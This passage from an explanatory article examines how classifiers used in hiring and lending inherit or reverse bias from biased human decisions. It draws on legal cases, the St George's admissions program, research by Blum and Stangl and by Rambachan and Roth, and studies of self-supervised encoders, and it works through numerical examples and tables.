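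In lending, the best-documented case is the Earnest settlement, although only part of it concerns label bias. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) summarises the allegation as training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". According to the office's settlement document, Earnest's refinancing model was at first a scorecard, for which people chose the variables and weights that they expected to predict default. Those were decisions about which features to use, so label bias applies only to the later model, which Earnest allegedly built to copy its refinancing decisions.

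According to the same document, underwriters making the refinancing decisions had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy for balancing them. They could give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, regardless of the model's score. Earnest had no practice for recording exceptions, and internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. The attorney general alleged that the college default rates produced a racial gap, but cited no measured gap from the underwriters' overrides.

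These remain allegations, because the parties settled without litigation or any admission by Earnest. As of late 2026, the company must still report under the settlement. If it used all the time allowed, its first compliance report was due in June 2026, and annual reports must follow for three years. Earnest must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and, for loans it made, the repayment history. Those records would let an auditor compare approvals with repayment.

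In hiring, the closest parallel is *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025. Arshon Harper, who is Black, applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster. He alleges that its screening software relied on past hiring data and on proxies for race such as postcode and education. That would be label bias combined with proxy features, but the complaint alone does not establish what data the software was trained on.

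In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software supplied by Workday discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed, and in May 2025 gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated or how Workday had trained it.

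### The labels most at risk

The size of the bias depends partly on how much the decision-maker relies on personal judgment. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs and 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. Gaps were largest in jobs that combined analytical and interpersonal work and involved little routine.

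The researchers explain this with a model in which an employer gives weight *E* to a subjective impression of the applicant and weight 1 − *E* to verifiable facts. Both groups are equally productive, but employers' impressions of minority applicants are less accurate. If the variance of the error in these impressions is *B* for majority applicants and *B*(1 + Δ) for minority applicants, the overall assessment of a minority applicant has extra variance of *E*²*B*Δ. With *B* and Δ fixed, doubling the weight on impressions quadruples the extra variance. When an assessment is less reliable, the employer estimates a promising applicant's productivity as closer to average, so fewer minority applicants meet a high hiring standard.

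Jobs differ in many ways besides the role of judgment, so comparing occupations cannot prove this explanation. Braun and colleagues therefore also assigned credentials at random. An internship in sales and client contact raised callbacks substantially, as did a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs with clear criteria, each also narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by about 4 points, more than enough to close a gap of roughly 2 points, though the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that depend more on judgment, the credentials did not narrow the gap. This counts against the assumption of a fixed flip rate, because a better CV seems to have protected applicants from a biased rejection in the jobs with clear criteria.

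Recruiting practices may also matter. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that made callbacks from a few central phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment.

The riskiest labels are therefore likely to be interview invitations, offers and hires that rest on one person's overall impression, especially for jobs like the supervisors' posts at Brook. A standard safety test would leave Brook's managers less room to favour one group, but it would measure less of what a supervisor does. In lending, an underwriter's unexplained override carries a similar risk. Approvals that follow a written rule depend less on the underwriter's judgment, but the rule may contain a proxy such as a college's default rate. Repayment on standard terms depends least on anyone's opinion of the borrower, but a lender can observe it only for applicants it approved.

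## Why the classifier inherits the bias, and when it does not

Training fits a model to its recorded labels, so a model trained on biased decisions usually makes biased decisions too. The size of the effect depends on how predictable the outcome is and how easily the model can infer an applicant's group. But a lender that trains on repayment instead of approvals, for example, can end up with a model that favours the group its loan officers discriminated against.

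### From flipped labels to a refused group

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives a simple mathematical model of how a classifier inherits bias. The model starts from the best rule, which is the yes-or-no rule that predicts the intended label with the fewest mistakes from the available features. The features don't fully determine the label, so even this rule gets a share *e* of applicants wrong. The model assumes that *e* is the same in both groups, and the same among applicants the rule accepts as among those it refuses. It also assumes that the rule accepts the same share of each group, which makes the groups equally qualified overall.

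As in the one-sided flipping described earlier, the labeler marks each qualified applicant in group B as unqualified with probability *v* and labels everyone in group A correctly.

Suppose Brook's hiring records fit this description and *e* is 0.2. Take 100 group B applicants whom the best rule would accept, of whom 80 can do the job. If *v* is 0.3, the managers rejected 24 of the 80 and hired 56. A classifier that minimises its mistakes on the records accepts applicants of a given kind if more than half of them have favourable labels, so it accepts all 100. If *v* is 0.4, the managers rejected 32 of the 80 and hired 48, which is fewer than half of the 100, so the classifier refuses them all. Favourable labels are even rarer among the applicants whom the best rule would refuse, so the classifier refuses everyone in group B.

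The classifier then rejects all 100 of these applicants, although the managers it learned from hired 48 of them. The managers' bias affected only some qualified applicants, whereas the classifier gives everyone with similar features the same answer.

In general, the share of favourable labels among these applicants is (1 − *e*)(1 − *v*). It stays above one half only while *v* is below 1 − 1/(2(1 − *e*)), which is 0.375 when *e* is 0.2. The limit would be 0.5 if the features predicted the outcome perfectly, and about 0.29 if *e* were 0.3. The harder an outcome is to predict, the less bias it takes for the classifier to reject a group's promising applicants. This is a problem in hiring, because a CV is a weak guide to job performance. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment implied that employers flipped about a third of Black applicants' favourable labels. At that rate, the classifier would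 still accept the promising applicants if *e* were 0.2, but not if it were 0.3.

Missing records lower the limit further if they mostly belong to qualified people. Suppose Brook has also lost the files of half its qualified group B applicants. Among the 100 applicants whom the best rule would accept, files remain for 40 qualified and 20 unqualified people, and the classifier starts refusing such applicants once *v* exceeds 0.25. Without flips, Brook would have to lose more than three-quarters of the qualified applicants' files before the classifier refused them.

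Blum and Stangl allow the best rule to differ between the groups. They point out that if one rule suited both, a firm could learn it from group A's correct labels and apply it to everyone. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity during training can recover the best rule from the biased records.

### Rankings suffer sooner

At a flip rate of 0.3, Brook's classifier still makes the right yes-or-no decisions. But an employer with few vacancies usually ranks applicants by score. Promising group B applicants score 0.56 and equally promising group A applicants score 0.8, so Brook would fill its places from group A first. Even a flip rate of 0.01 would put group B second, because its promising applicants would score 0.792.

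That example is extreme because it gives every promising applicant the same chance of being able to do the job. Suppose instead that the chances in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two groups are the same size, and Brook shortlists the top fifth of all applicants. A group B applicant with a true chance *c* of being able to do the job gets a score of (1 − *v*)*c*, while a group A applicant with the same chance gets *c*.

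| Share of group B's favourable labels flipped | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 8% | 23% | 17% |
| 20% | 29% | 11% |
| 33% | 36% | 4% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% |

The 8% row uses the average flip rate implied by Kline and colleagues' experiment with large companies, and the 33% row uses Bertrand and Mullainathan's. In the 33% row, a group B applicant needs a 96% chance of being able to do the job to be shortlisted, compared with 64% for a group A applicant.

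### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

So far, the classifier has known each applicant's group. Blum and Stangl note that their analysis also covers a model without that information, if it can infer the group from its other features. A short calculation shows what happens when the model infers the group imperfectly.

Take all the applicants who share the same features, and suppose that a fraction *π* of them belong to group B. In both groups, a share *m* of these applicants are qualified. Group A's members all have correct labels, and group B's lose a fraction *v* of their favourable ones. The average recorded label, which is the score that training produces, is therefore

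(1 − *π*)*m* + *πm*(1 − *v*) = *m*(1 − *πv*).

Let *m* be 0.8 and *v* be 0.3. If the features contain no information about group and the groups are the same size, *π* is one half for everybody. Every applicant with these qualifications then scores 0.68, which is too low, but the error does not affect the ranking. If some features instead act as proxies for group, so that *π* is 0.95 for one kind of CV and 0.05 for another, the first kind scores 0.57 and the second 0.79. That gap is about nine-tenths of what it would be if the model had been given everyone's group.

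Proxy features improve the model's predictions even if they have nothing to do with the job, because they indicate an applicant's likely group, which helps predict what the managers decided. The resulting penalty depends on how closely an application resembles those from group B, so it also affects some members of group A.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a similar result for numerical ratings. Suppose assessors add half a point to men's ratings on average and subtract half a point from women's, regardless of what else the application contains. Someone then rewrites a woman's application to look like a man's, which raises the probability that the applicant is male, given the model's inputs, from 10% to 90%. The label bias raises the model's score by 0.8 points, which is the one-point difference in treatment multiplied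 by the 0.8 increase in probability. The same formula holds if the inputs are a learned representation instead of the raw features.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Ceccon and colleagues measured this effect by flipping 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels. They left the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs and compared the groups' true positive rates, the share of people with favourable test labels whom the model classified correctly.

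The table gives averages over ten runs for five of their tests. The chest X-ray test used a neural network, and the others used logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. The second column shows how well the remaining features revealed a person's group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction task and disadvantaged group | Group revealed by other features | Disadvantaged group, no flips | Disadvantaged group, 20% flipped | Disadvantaged group, all flipped | Advantaged group, no flips | Advantaged group, all flipped |
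|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 53% | 40% | 5% | 61% | 60% |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 0.998 | 44% | 40% | 3% | 46% | 52% |
| Good credit risk, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 82% | 78% | 54% | 89% | 79% |
| In employment, non-white | 0.68 | 79% | 77% | 66% | 83% | 75% |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 68% | 55% | 7% | 85% | 22% |

Where the features predicted sex almost perfectly, the bias harmed only women. The features in the reoffending data predicted race much less accurately, so the penalty extended to white defendants, whose true positive rate also fell sharply. The formula *m*(1 − *πv*) predicts this when *π* is similar for everyone. The employment data also had only weak proxies for race, but non-white people made up just 11% of the sample, so flipping their labels changed the averages less.

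Ceccon and colleagues tested the role of proxies more directly on the income and employment data. They removed the features most closely correlated with group membership, one at a time, and the flipped labels widened the gap between groups by less after each removal.

When 20% of women's favourable labels in the income data were flipped, their true positive rate fell by 13 percentage points, about a quarter of its original level. This fall would be easy to miss because the model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on favourable and unfavourable cases, fell only from 77% to 76%. A firm testing the model against its own biased labels would not see even this small drop in balanced accuracy.

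Deleting records did much less harm than flipping labels. On the income data, the true positive rate was 8 points lower for women than for men before any changes. Deleting 80% of the women from the training data widened that gap to 9 points, and deleting all of them widened it to 21 points, the same as flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels. On the credit data, deleting any number of young borrowers left the gap at 6 or 7 points, but flipping all of their favourable labels widened it to 25 points.

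Blum and Stangl's analysis helps explain the difference. Deleting a group's records at random leaves the proportion of favourable labels in the rest unchanged, while flipping favourable labels to unfavourable ones reduces it. If a firm deletes all of the group's records, its model applies the other group's rule to everyone, which does little harm when the two groups' best rules are similar.

Collecting more records from a disadvantaged group can therefore make a classifier less fair if the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues compared models trained without the disadvantaged group with models trained with the group included but 20% of its favourable labels flipped. In six of eight tests, the gap in true positive rates was smaller when they left the group out. The evidence is weak, because the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one test. That test used the income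 data with unmarried people as the disadvantaged group, and leaving them out narrowed the gap even when no labels were flipped. The result is a reason to check new labels before adding them, but it does not show that leaving a group out is generally better.

The test labels in these experiments came from the original datasets, which may already be biased. If they are, the results show the effect of adding more bias.

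### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of the school's 2,500 annual applicants on their written applications alone, and about 70% of the rest received offers. Franglen, an assessor himself, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate those choices, hoping to save time and make the process more consistent.

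In 1979, the school had both the program and the assessors grade that year's applicants, and the two agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

According to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), the national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from two proxies, the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then penalised applicants based on the race it had inferred. IEEE Spectrum reports that it could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average.

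Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986 when he passed an office where an administrator was using the program. In Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, he recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant twice, in effect running a correspondence experiment on the program. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have led to an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection because high scores counted against applicants. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties.

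Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their race or sex. They stressed that the program had added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

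Franglen wrote the rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense. Zuiderveen Borgesius nevertheless treats the earlier admissions files as the program's training data, which is fair because Franglen adjusted the program until it agreed with past decisions. A program fitted to biased decisions inherits their bias, whether a person or an algorithm does the fitting.

The school took the high rate of agreement as proof that the program could replace the assessors. But the test compared the program with recorded labels, so removing the penalties for race and sex would have lowered the agreement. When some staff questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen told them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference.

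Comparing St George's with other schools would not have exposed the problem either, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The commission could prove discrimination because the program contained explicit weights, which nobody could have obtained from the assessors.

### Amazon's résumé tool and a rival explanation

The résumé tool that Amazon abandoned penalised words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the company's past hiring decisions were biased against women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have lacked a job-relevant feature correlated with sex and used "women's" as a stand-in for it. This could happen even if every label was correct.

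An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a job depends on experience with a particular computer system, and the model's features do not record that experience. 80% of applicants with the experience would succeed, compared with 30% of those without it.

| | Missing feature, correct labels | Missing feature, biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the experience | 60% | 60% |
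| Women with the experience | 40% | 60% |
| Men with favourable labels | 60% | 60% |
| Women with favourable labels | 50% | 50% |
| Women's penalty if the employer adds the feature | Disappears | Remains |

In the first case, fewer women have the experience, and the recruiters label everyone correctly. In the second, men and women are equally experienced, but the recruiters flip one in six of the women's favourable labels. The model's training data has the same pattern in both cases, with favourable labels 10 percentage points less common on résumés that mention "women's".

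If the labels are correct, adding the missing feature, experience, removes the model's penalty on the word "women's", because men and women with the same experience have the same success rate. If the labels are biased, the penalty persists, because experienced women have favourable labels only 67% of the time, compared with 80% for experienced men.

Isley and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right for Amazon, and both could be right. The case is therefore weaker evidence of label bias than St George's, where the commission could inspect the rules and Franglen had openly copied them from the assessors. The repair also depends on the explanation, since an employer needs better data about applicants if features are missing but has to address the labels themselves if those are biased.

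### When the bias reverses

In the examples so far, the bias changed the labels. It can also determine which people have a label at all. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, studied this second route and found that it can have the opposite effect: the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more the resulting model favours that group. They call this bias reversal. For a lender, it requires three conditions:

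- The lender observes repayment only on the loans it granted, and trains the model only on those loans.
- The loan officers judge each applicant's chance of repaying correctly, but demand a higher chance from group B. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.
- The officers know something relevant that the data do not record, such as how convincingly an applicant explained a missed payment.

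Rambachan and Roth also assume that the lender records repayment accurately, so there is no label bias.

Suppose Alder has 100 applicants from each group, all with the same recorded features. From what they learn in conversation, the officers can divide each group into five sets of 20, whose chances of repaying are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The average is 70% in both groups. The officers lend to anyone in group A with at least a 60% chance of repaying, so 80 people get loans, and their expected repayment rate is 75%. The table shows the results for group B as the officers raise its cut-off.

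| Cut-off for group B | Loans granted per 100 applicants | Share of borrowers expected to repay | Expected repaid loans per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| 70% | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| 80% | 40 | 85% | 34 |
| 90% | 20 | 90% | 18 |

A model trained on granted loans learns the repayment rates in the third column. If the officers treat the groups equally, the model predicts a 75% chance of repayment for both. If they hold group B to an 80% cut-off, the model predicts 85% for group B and still predicts 75% for group A.

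The argument does not depend on these numbers. For any combination of recorded features, the model predicts the average repayment rate among the borrowers who have them. Raising group B's cut-off removes the borrowers with the lowest chances of repaying, and removing the lowest values from a set raises the average of the rest. Group A's cut-off has not moved, so its predictions stay the same. In symbols, let *μ* be the average chance of repaying among all applicants with these features, and *u* the amount by which the unrecorded information raises or lowers an individual's chance. If the officers require a chance of *c* from group A and *c* + *t* from group B, the model's prediction for group B is

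*μ* + the average of *u* among applicants with *u* ≥ *c* + *t* − *μ*.

The second term can only rise or stay the same as *t*, the extra demand on group B, increases.

The same reasoning applies to an employer that trains its model on job performance. If managers demand more from group B applicants, the ones they hire are better than their CVs suggest, and the model rates future group B applicants higher as a result.

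The model's prediction for group B is more favourable but less accurate. The true repayment rate in the example is 70% for both groups, so the model overestimates both, and group B by more. If Alder used the model to lend to everyone with a predicted chance of at least 80%, it would approve all 100 group B applicants and refuse all 100 from group A. It would expect 15 defaults and get 30, and the extra defaults would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

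### How fragile the reversal is

If the officers had no unrecorded information, they would have no basis for choosing among applicants with the same features. Those who borrowed would be typical of the rest, and the model would correctly predict 70% for both groups.

The result also depends on the kind of discrimination. Suppose the officers judge group A carefully but pay little attention to group B, and approve 40 of its 100 applicants more or less at random. About 70% of those borrowers will repay, compared with 75% in group A, so the model favours group A. Rambachan and Roth warn that their conclusion may not hold when decision-makers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than the other. Braun and colleagues attributed racial gaps in callbacks to less accurate judgement, so an employer cannot assume that training on job performance will reverse its managers' bias.

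The result still holds under some random error. Rambachan and Roth prove this when, among applicants with the same features and group, the officers' mistakes are unrelated to repayment and to the unrecorded information, and the distribution of those mistakes meets a technical condition.

Deleting the sensitive attribute can weaken the reversal. If the remaining features reveal group membership perfectly, deleting the attribute does not change the model's predictions, and proxy features now favour the disadvantaged group. If they reveal it only partly, greater bias can move the average gap between the groups in either direction.

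Reversal also hurts a group that decision-makers favour. If Alder's officers had lent to group B on easier terms, more of the group's borrowers would have defaulted, and the model would have scored its future applicants lower.

### How the choice of label restores inheritance

Alder could also use the same files to train a model on the officers' decisions, and it would learn the second column of the table. As the officers raise group B's cut-off from 60% to 90%, the group's approval rate falls from 80% to 20%, and the model's score falls with it. Rambachan and Roth prove that this always happens when the label is the decision itself, and note that developers of hiring algorithms commonly use that label. If the Massachusetts attorney general was right that Earnest designed a model to replicate its refinancing decisions, that model is another example.

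Alder could also keep repayment as the label but make the mistake described earlier, recording everyone it refused as a defaulter. The model would then learn the scores in the last column, where group B's score falls from 60% to 18%. An analyst might do this without meaning to discriminate, such as by filling blank repayment fields with zeros. Some medical prediction models treat missing outcomes this way.

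With an 80% cut-off for group B and 60% for group A, the three choices give the following scores.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among borrowers only | 75% | 85% |
| The officer's decision | 80% | 40% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 60% | 34% |

Only the model trained on borrowers ranks group B higher. The bias affects which records that model learns from, but each label is still correct. In the other two cases, everyone has a label, but the officers' bias makes that label a worse measure of whether the person would repay.

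Rambachan and Roth tested these predictions on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013, which include more than 350,000 police searches. Here, a biased officer searches Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, so a smaller share of those searches turns up contraband. Rambachan and Roth simulated different levels of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. They also withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, so that these reasons could stand in for unrecorded information.

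As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on the results of searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the population, while models trained on the decision to search, or on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. The researchers built the three conditions into the simulation. It therefore confirms that the effects appear in realistic data, but it cannot show how often real lenders or employers meet those conditions.

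### What a model can learn from inconsistent decisions

Inconsistent decisions can also help a model avoid inheriting bias. Rambachan and Roth cite a 2019 working paper by the economist Bo Cowgill, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, which shows that a model trained on selective labels can improve on human decisions if those decisions are noisy enough. When decisions are noisy, an employer hires some people whom a consistently biased decision-maker would have rejected, and then learns how they perform.

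Suppose Brook's managers dislike career breaks, which are more common in group B. If they rejected every applicant with a career break, Brook would have no evidence about how such people perform. But the managers are inconsistent, and on good days they hire some of them. Of 200 such applicants, they hire 20, and 16 of these (80%) do the job well. If only 70% of the other recruits do well, a model trained on performance will learn that a career break is no reason to reject someone. Twenty people are too few to be sure, but more records of the same kind would settle the question.

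This works only if the exceptions are close to random. If the managers hired the 20 because each had impressed them in a way the CV did not show, the performance of those 20 would be weak evidence of how the other 180 would have performed. The model would overrate applicants with career breaks, as it does in bias reversal.

Brook must also use job performance as the training label. If the label is the hiring decision, the model learns that managers reject nine in ten applicants with career breaks, and a yes-or-no classifier then rejects all ten.

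## The argument for learning the representation without labels

A firm whose only labels are biased decisions might still hope to limit the damage by keeping those decisions away from the encoder. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, make the case for this directly. They study self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder on tasks built from the data alone, such as the contrastive and fill-in tasks described earlier. Put as premises, their reasoning is:

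1. Discrimination enters a model through the labels.
2. An encoder trained on those labels builds the discrimination into its features.
3. An encoder trained without the labels is free of it.
4. A head trained afterwards has little power to put it back.

Yfantidou and colleagues offer this argument as a hypothesis. They warn that pretraining can still pick up bias from the data and that fine-tuning can amplify it, but they expect fine-tuning to have "limited capacity to bias precomputed representations" compared with training a model on the labels from scratch.

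### Where discrimination enters

The correspondence experiments support the idea that discrimination enters through the labels. Employers responded differently to equally good CVs, so the bias was in their responses rather than in the CVs. Favier and colleagues model bias in the same way, as a process that flips labels and leaves the features unchanged. If all discrimination worked this way, CVs without the hiring decisions would contain no trace of it.

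In *A study on the distribution of social biases*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo reject what they describe as a common assumption, that training without labels avoids bias, because they found social associations in image encoders trained this way. Hiring and lending data have a further problem, because one firm's labels become another firm's features. A CV lists promotions that earlier managers granted, and a credit file shows loans that earlier lenders approved. If Brook pretrains an encoder on CVs without its own managers' decisions, the encoder still learns from the decisions of applicants' previous employers.

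### What label-trained encoders learn

The second premise has better evidence. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained networks to detect disease in medical images. In some runs, they first relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They then froze each encoder and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's group. With the biased labels, encoders kept more group information when the images contained more of it. With the original labels, they found no significant link between how much group information the images contained and how much the encoders kept.

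*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) shows mathematically how an encoder trained with labels can learn a sensitive attribute. It analyses a version of contrastive learning that uses labels to decide which images should have similar representations. In an idealised dataset where each class goes with a different sensitive attribute, learning the attribute lowers the training loss just as learning the class does, so the encoder learns both.

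Biased labels also change where a network places people in its representation. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a network to sort mammograms into dense and non-dense tissue. They first relabelled some dense images from one make of scanner as non-dense. When that make was a small and recognisable part of the data, its dense images shifted towards the non-dense ones, while images from the dominant make stayed roughly in place.

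This supports the case against training an encoder on biased labels, but it doesn't show that an encoder trained without labels will contain less information about the group. Training on labels pushes an encoder to discard information that doesn't help predict them. If the labels are sound and the group is irrelevant to them, that can include information about the group. Training on a general task doesn't create this pressure.

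### What an encoder keeps without labels

An encoder trained without Brook's decisions can't have learned from them, so in a narrow sense the third premise is true by definition. Yfantidou and colleagues add that contrastive training encourages a representation to ignore irrelevant variation, which is also a goal of removing bias. But the encoder learns to ignore only what differs between the two versions of an item. Two crops of a photograph differ in position but show the same person, so the encoder learns to ignore position, while nothing in this training teaches it to ignore sex.

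Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. The usual contrastive objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the representations of the two versions, and training raises this bound. Anything the versions share can contribute to it. For example, if half of all applicants are women, recognising that an application came from a woman rules out half of the wrong matches. In the paper's speech example, after ordinary contrastive training on recordings of 251 people, a simple classifier could identify the speaker 93% of the time, even though the encoder had not been trained to identify speakers.

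Filling in hidden features can have the same effect. In the earlier example, two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 400 otherwise unrelated features. Suppose an encoder gets 100 of the features and has to predict the other 300. Within either group, the visible features don't help predict the hidden ones, so the only useful thing to learn from them is which group the person belongs to. With 100 features, the best guess of the person's group is right 84% of the time. Real features are also related through income, occupation and much else, so an encoder would learn those things too, but knowing the group would still help it predict the hidden features.

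Some methods stop the encoder from giving everyone the same representation by controlling how the representations are spread overall, for example by requiring them to cover a sphere evenly. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* that this doesn't make the groups mix. Men could occupy one half of the sphere and women the other, and together they would still cover it evenly.

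Label independence therefore doesn't bring group independence with it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Representation reveals the group | Representation does not reveal the group |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on past decisions | Alder fits an encoder to its officers' verdicts | Alder does the same, with a constraint that removes group information |
| Encoder trained without them | Brook uses a general text embedding of whole CVs | Brook pretrains on a few test scores that have the same distribution in every group |

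### How well a head resists wrong labels

The best support for the fourth premise comes from research on random label errors. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) randomly flipped 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network they pretrained contrastively and then fine-tuned on these labels still classified 72% of new photographs correctly. Without the pretraining, the best of eleven methods designed for noisy labels reached 69.5%, and eight stayed below 40%. With only 20% of labels flipped, pretraining alone gave no advantage over the best of those methods.

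Their explanation applies most cleanly to a frozen encoder with a linear head. They assume that the data form tight, well-separated clusters, each from a single class. Contrastive training then produces a representation with one strong direction for each cluster and very little variation in any other direction. A head with a penalty on large weights can fit patterns along the strong directions but hardly any along the weak ones. Correct labels follow the strong directions because everyone in a cluster has the same correct label. Random errors affect scattered individuals, so the head mostly cannot fit them.

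Xue and colleagues prove that, for two classes and clusters of equal size, the head recovers the correct label of every training example as long as somewhat less than half of the labels are wrong. This limit gets closer to one half as the clusters get tighter. Fine-tuning the whole network gives weaker protection because the network eventually fits the wrong labels too, although pretraining delays this.

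Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, found that after contrastive pretraining, even a standard training method could beat the leading specialised one when many labels were wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, recommend extracting features without the labels, then fitting a simple classifier as if every label were right. This method was 95.7% accurate on a version of CIFAR-10 where human annotators had got 40% of the labels wrong.

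Two studies of fine-tuning point the other way. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), Baksi, Singh and Joshi of the bank Wells Fargo tried to reduce bias in language models before fine-tuning them as classifiers. This had minimal effect, whereas slightly changing how often terms occurred together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that, in a test on photographs of faces, changing the strength of a misleading correlation in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% cut a pretrained model's bias almost in half. These results suggest that sound fine-tuning data can reduce a pretrained model's bias, but also that a bank could end up with a biased model if it fine-tunes on its officers' biased decisions.

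Both studies let the later data change the encoder, so neither settles what happens when a firm freezes it and trains only the head.

### What the head learns from biased labels

A head trained on a frozen encoder still learns the average recorded label among people with the same representation, so freezing the encoder doesn't solve the problem of label bias.

Call the representation *z*, and let *b*(*z*) be group B's share of the truly qualified people there. As before, each qualified member of group B loses the favourable label with probability *v*, and every other label is correct. A fraction *v* × *b*(*z*) of the qualified people at *z* therefore lose their favourable labels, so

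P(recorded yes | *z*) = P(truly yes | *z*) × (1 − *v* × *b*(*z*)).

The earlier formula *m*(1 − *πv*) is the special case where both groups are equally likely to be qualified at *z*.

Suppose Brook's applicants all have an 80% chance of being able to do the job, and *v* is 0.4. Half have a representation typical of group B, and 90% of the qualified people with that representation are in group B. The other half have a representation typical of group A, and 10% of the qualified people with that one are in group B. Applicants in the first half score 0.8 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.512, and those in the second score 0.8 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.768. The table compares this case with a representation that reveals nothing about the group and one that reveals it perfectly, for two groups of equal size.

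| Share of group B among the qualified, at the two kinds of representation | Score, typical of B | Score, typical of A | Average score, group B | Average score, group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.512 | 0.768 | 0.538 | 0.742 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.480 | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.800 |

In the middle row, an applicant whose representation is typical of group B has an 80% chance of being able to do the job, but ranks below anyone of the other kind with more than a 53% chance. In the top row, the ranking is unaffected, but Brook would still hire too few people if it used a fixed cut-off such as 0.7.

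The formula does not depend on how Brook trained the encoder. An encoder trained on the managers' decisions and one trained on unlabelled CVs lead to the same scores if their representations are equally informative about ability and about group. The ranking depends on whether the representation reveals the group.

Strictly, group B's share of the qualified people has to be the same at every *z*, and group independence alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the groups are equally common at every value of *z*, but 100% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified at one of these values. The true rate there is still 80%, but group B makes up only 37.5% of the qualified people, so the score is 0.68 instead of 0.64. This distortion is much smaller than the one in the middle row of the table.

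Medical images provide a test, because some reveal a patient's group much better than others. Jones and colleagues call this subgroup separability, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes it as an overlooked property of medical data. It ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After Jones and colleagues relabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients, accuracy did not fall significantly in any test with separability below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group but mostly held for the other group.

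Stanley and colleagues compared scanner makes, which their network could identify perfectly, with three random groups that no network could tell apart. In each case, they relabelled the images of 30% of one group's patients in the second-densest tissue category. When they relabelled images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up under 3% of the data, the share of that make's dense images that the network recognised fell from 92% to 75%. For the dominant make, the share stayed at 91%.

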